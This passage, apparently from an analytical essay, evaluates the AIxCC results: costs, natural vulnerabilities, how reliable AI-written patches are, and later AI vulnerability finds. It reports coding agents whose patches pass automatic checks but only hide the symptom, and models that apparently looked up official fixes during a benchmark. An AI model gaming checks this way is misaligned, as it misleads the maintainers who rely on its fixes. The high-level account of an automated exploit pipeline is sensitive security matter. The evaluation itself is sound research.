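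The $152 figure cannot be the average cost per success. Carney put total spending at $359,000, which at $152 each would mean about 2,360 successes, but the seven systems patched only 43 planted vulnerabilities. It doesn't fit as a cost per task either, since dividing the total by seven teams' attempts at 53 tasks gives about $970 per attempt.

Even Carney's own definition is hard to reconcile with the later analysis. Zhang and colleagues count 590 submissions of all four kinds after removing duplicates, including incorrect ones. Their accuracy rates imply that about 430 were correct, which would put the cost at roughly $830 per distinct success.

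The most likely explanation is that DARPA counted duplicates. Lacrosse sent more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw, which would make up about half of the 2,360 successes. Neither Carney's slides nor DARPA's announcement explains how duplicates were counted, so this is an inference. If it is right, the successes of Lacrosse, which finished last, would have cost about $6.50 each.

The cost per distinct vulnerability is more useful. The seven teams together spent $359,000 to find 54 planted vulnerabilities and the 18 natural ones that DARPA counted, or about $5,000 each. That figure is high because the teams often paid to find the same flaw several times. For someone running a single system, the per-team figures in the table are a better guide. Theori spent $940 per vulnerability and Team Atlanta $2,400, which shows how much the cost depends on the system's design. A correct patch cost more,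 about $1,600 for Theori and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These costs are still small next to the larger bug bounties, which DARPA says can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is loose, however, because a bounty hunter also has to choose a target and often has no harness to start from.

These figures cover only the final run. For development, each team also received $100,000 in cloud computing and $150,000 in model credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Kim and colleagues, and could pay for more model use itself. Three practice rounds had their own budgets. The organisers also negotiated usage limits for Anthropic's models that were more than four times the standard ones. The costs per vulnerability exclude all this support, as well as two years of work by seven teams of specialists.

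## Do the results carry over to real projects and their maintainers?

### The natural vulnerabilities

The systems also found bugs that nobody had planted, which is the most direct reply to the objection that planted bugs are artificial. At the award ceremony, Carney announced 18 of these natural vulnerabilities, six in C and 12 in Java, compared with one in the semifinal. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws, three of them without a proof of vulnerability, but none of the C flaws.

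Two other counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 natural vulnerabilities in 10 projects, with patches for 12, and credit every team with at least one. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers at Ada Logics, a security firm that checked the candidates before anyone reported them to the projects, reproduced 27 issues. Woeste works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which managed the disclosures.

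No source reconciles the three figures. The 18 was provisional, since Carney promised in the slides to give more information once disclosure was complete. Zhang and colleagues also had longer to sort the crashes. The difference between 25 and 27 may only be a disagreement about which crashes had the same cause.

The later count includes more flaws but hardly any more patches. On that count, the systems patched 48% of the 25 natural vulnerabilities they found, compared with 80% of the planted ones. The sample is too small for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that the planted flaws were easier to repair.

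Not all 27 issues mattered. Some had disappeared because the projects had since changed their code. OSS-Fuzz had already found one, which the project had not yet fixed. Others fell outside a project's threat model, its statement of which dangers it tries to guard against. Apache POI, for example, tells users to expect any type of exception when it processes a document. An exception is Java's signal that something has gone wrong, and POI leaves the surrounding application to handle it. An input that causes an exception can therefore crash a harness without POI's developers considering it a vulnerability. Woeste doesn't say how many issues fell into each group, so the share of the 27 that were security problems is unknown.

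Woeste also reports that some projects fixed bugs before being told about them, probably because AIxCC teams had already given them the new harnesses, which then exposed the same bugs. If so, those projects had mainly lacked a harness, and ordinary fuzzing could find the bugs once they had one.

None of these counts can be turned into a detection rate. The 25 could be most of the flaws that the supplied harnesses could reach, or a small fraction. By February 2026, FuzzingBrain, which grew out of the fourth-placed team's system, had reported three more flaws in PDFBox and one each in curl and libxml2, all projects used in the final. These later finds do not settle the question, because the flaws may lie in newer code or in places that the competition's harnesses did not reach.

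The natural finds therefore show that systems built on mid-2025 models could find unknown, unplanted flaws in real projects, including curl, but not how often they could do so. This is good evidence against the idea that the systems could only solve puzzles written for them.

### When a patch passes the tests and is still wrong

One planted flaw in Commons Compress involved symbolic links, small files that point to other files. A malicious archive can use such a link to make a program write outside the folder where it is unpacking. The right repair is to check where each link leads and reject any that lead outside the folder. One coding agent instead rewrote relative links as absolute paths. This stopped the attack and passed the tests, but it also changed harmless archives. If a user unpacked one and later moved the folder, its links would still point to the old location.

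Zhang and colleagues measured how often experts reject AI-written patches that pass automatic checks. For each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, they gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and a simpler agent from Team Atlanta's system, an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash report. Both agents used models available at the time of the competition. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but two experts rejected 20 of those patches (38%). They rejected 26 of the simpler agent's 57 passing patches (46%).

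Some rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by capping a loop's iterations instead of fixing the error that made it endless. Others blocked one route to the flaw but left another open. One patch for systemd removed a call that released memory, which stopped the crash but caused a memory leak.

The teams' patch accuracy in the final ranged from 23% for Fuzzing Brain to 100% for Shellphish. Team Atlanta reached 84%, Trail of Bits 79% and Theori 32%. A patch counted as an error if it failed any of the organisers' checks. Submitting extra patches for the same flaw also lowered the rate, and Zhang and colleagues think Theori and Fuzzing Brain had low accuracy largely because they removed duplicates poorly. Shellphish was selective, submitting few patches and fuzzing each repaired program for five minutes first.

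Zhang and colleagues conclude that the full systems of Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits were more reliable than the agents, based on error rates of 16% to 21% for the teams and 38% to 46% for the agents. The full systems probably were more reliable, since they tested patches against several crashing inputs and had models criticise the results. But the size of the advantage is uncertain, because the team rates are shares of all submitted patches, while the agent rates cover only patches that had already passed the automatic checks.

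AIxCC's tests were still stricter than many. *PatchBench* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog summarising the benchmark of that name, reports that checking only whether the crash is gone inflates success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. It also reports that about one fix in four is a memorised copy of the published patch, a problem that newly written planted bugs avoid.

### How newer models do at patching

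In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of the winning team, Team Atlanta, repeated the patching experiment with the agents available in February 2026. They tried ten combinations of agent and model once each on the same 63 flaws and checked all 630 results by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 flaws, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. The earlier figure pooled three runs, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

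By this measure, one off-the-shelf agent could fix slightly more of the planted flaws than the 43 that all seven competition systems patched between them. But the agents had an easier job, because they were given a crashing input for every flaw, while the systems had to find their own.

About 20% of the best combination's passing patches were still wrong. The most common fault among the 145 rejected patches was changing the program's normal behaviour. On a Log4j task, many agents restricted JNDI lookup to certain protocols, when the right fix was to disable the feature. The famous Log4Shell flaw was in the same feature, which strengthens the suspicion that the organisers reused that flaw.

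AI models did worse on a harder test, reported in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) by 1Password, which makes a password manager. The company used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to generate 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux and Chrome. Each flaw needed changes in several places. The company excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to look up the official fix. Of the rest, 26.0% repaired the flaw cleanly, 20.1% repaired it but changed unrelated behaviour, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one or both.

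Better information helped only a little. The clean share was 31% when the model received carefully checked guidance, and 15% when the guidance was wrong. 1Password has since acknowledged that its cost limits and default tool settings may have limited the agents' performance. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a commentator's blog post, objects that, according to the company's own paper, the grading system missed most of the defects it was built to catch. Missed defects are a reason to distrust the exact figures, though they would make the 26% too high rather than too low.

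The 1Password result does not contradict Team Atlanta's. The AIxCC flaws covered many projects and types but were not chosen to be hard to repair, and Zhang and colleagues describe many of them as textbook errors with well-known fixes. A high score on such flaws is useful because many real flaws are similar, but it is much weaker evidence that a system can repair flaws that require changes to several parts of a program.

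### What the competition left out of a maintainer's job

The organisers modelled the tasks on events in a maintainer's normal work. A full scan represented the release of a new version, a delta scan represented a code change, and the bug-report task represented an alert from a code analyser. But the systems started with a working build and a set of harnesses, and they finished when the server accepted their answers.

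A maintainer who receives a report has to decide whether the project regards the behaviour as a security problem, as the POI example shows. The competition barely tested this judgement. The closest task was assessing 13 bug reports, of which eight were valid and five false. The sixth-placed team, 42-b3yond-6ug, judged ten correctly and Shellphish nine. Answering "valid" every time would have been right eight times. Team Atlanta accepted a report only if it matched a crash that its system had already produced, and still accepted two of the false ones.

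Specialists at Ada Logics sorted the natural vulnerabilities through several rounds of testing, and consulted the teams and organisers, so that maintainers would receive only proven bugs. The outcome of the disclosures therefore reflects the specialists' work as well as the systems'. Woeste suggests that future systems should check their findings against a project's documentation before reporting them.

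Chin and colleagues note that the curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers, and FFmpeg's developers complained that Google was sending them valid bugs without patches. AIxCC addressed FFmpeg's complaint directly by rewarding patches more than proofs that a bug exists. But someone still has to review the patches. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, and checking them by hand took one person a week.

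The number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). One reviewer gave up work on the kernel's memory-management code because of the time wasted on poor AI-written patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. But Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, credited AI fixes with most of the progress in a recent version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. AIxCC is little help in predicting whether AI will assist maintainers more than it burdens them, because its scoring barely penalized an occasional bad submission and no one had to read the patches before the server tested them.

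### Why the released systems were hard to reuse

All seven teams published their code, so in principle any project could have run the systems. In March 2026, more than six months after the final, Chin and colleagues found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". Most depended on the competition's cloud environment, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's required more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. The teams had also built each system as a single large unit, and Shellphish's combined 53 components. A developer who wanted one team's fuzzer and another's patching agent would have had to rebuild one of them.

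Chin and colleagues had an interest in stressing the problem, since most of them belong to Team Atlanta and they were introducing OSS-CRS, their own framework for running such systems on ordinary computers. Their own comparison makes the problem look slightly less severe, because Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain had released standalone versions and Shellphish had published a guide to running its system locally. Cost was another obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that the teams could spend hundreds of dollars on each task, while a small project needs something cheap that runs on one machine.

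DARPA had anticipated some of these difficulties. It and other agencies set aside $1.4 million for finalists that could show they had deployed their systems in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The difficulties don't cast doubt on the number of bugs the systems reportedly found, but they do show that "available" in DARPA's announcements meant only that the code was public, and that a maintainer might not be able to use it.

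### Finds since the competition

Three of the teams have since reported vulnerabilities in unmodified software:

| Source of the finds | Found | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | not given | not given |

The figures in the last two rows come from Woeste, and the 17 confirmed bugs include the nine that were fixed. Team Atlanta found bugs in 16 projects, including PHP and memcached. These bugs probably include the ten, three of high severity, that Chin and colleagues found in eight projects after moving the winning system to OSS-CRS. Twelve of the bugs that 42-b3yond-6ug found are in the Linux kernel and related components.

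FuzzingBrain's campaign is the most informative because it did without the harnesses that the competition supplied, which were one of the main aids to competitors. A language model wrote the harnesses instead, and fuzzers ran on each target for 20 hours or more. Before reporting a crash, the team checked that the harness had called the code properly and had entered it at a point that outside input could reach. The team says that fewer than 5% of its reports were false alarms.

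The 62 finds still vary in importance. Two of the six in the printing system CUPS appear, from their names, to be in fuzzing harnesses rather than the product. But the flaw reported in curl lets a user bypass authentication through a reused connection, a kind that a crash-based contest would usually miss. Maintainers' responses also varied. Apache Avro, a data-storage library, fixed all three of its bugs, while the Bluetooth project BlueZ had fixed none of its five by February 2026.

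These campaigns are small beside what a newer model did in November 2026. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automatic pipeline that searched the Linux kernel for local privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a computer. Some agents looked for candidate flaws and others analysed them. Later stages validated the flaws, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and wrote patches. In one run, the pipeline validated 948 vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them, and the model use cost $1.2 million. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents built working exploits for all 948, at about $1,280 each.

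AI can now find large numbers of serious flaws in real, heavily used software and show that an attacker could use them. AIxCC required only a crash, and its systems spent roughly $900 to $2,700 per vulnerability, excluding Lacrosse, which broke down early. OpenAI's figure covers only model use, so the costs are not strictly comparable, but OpenAI's newer system clearly delivered far more at a similar cost. Its 948 patches are a weaker result than the exploits, because kernel developers may not accept them.

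These finds do not show that the AIxCC score measured the ability to find flaws in real projects. To test that, someone would have to run the competition's systems on unmodified software under equal conditions and see whether the high scorers found more. The published totals do not follow the ranking, since the fourth-placed team reports 62 finds, the winner 25 and the sixth-placed team 22. But each team chose its own targets and spent a different amount of effort, so the mismatch is not evidence against the score either. The kernel flaws that OpenAI's pipeline found are even weaker evidence about the score, because the pipeline never entered the competition and ran on a model more than a year newer.
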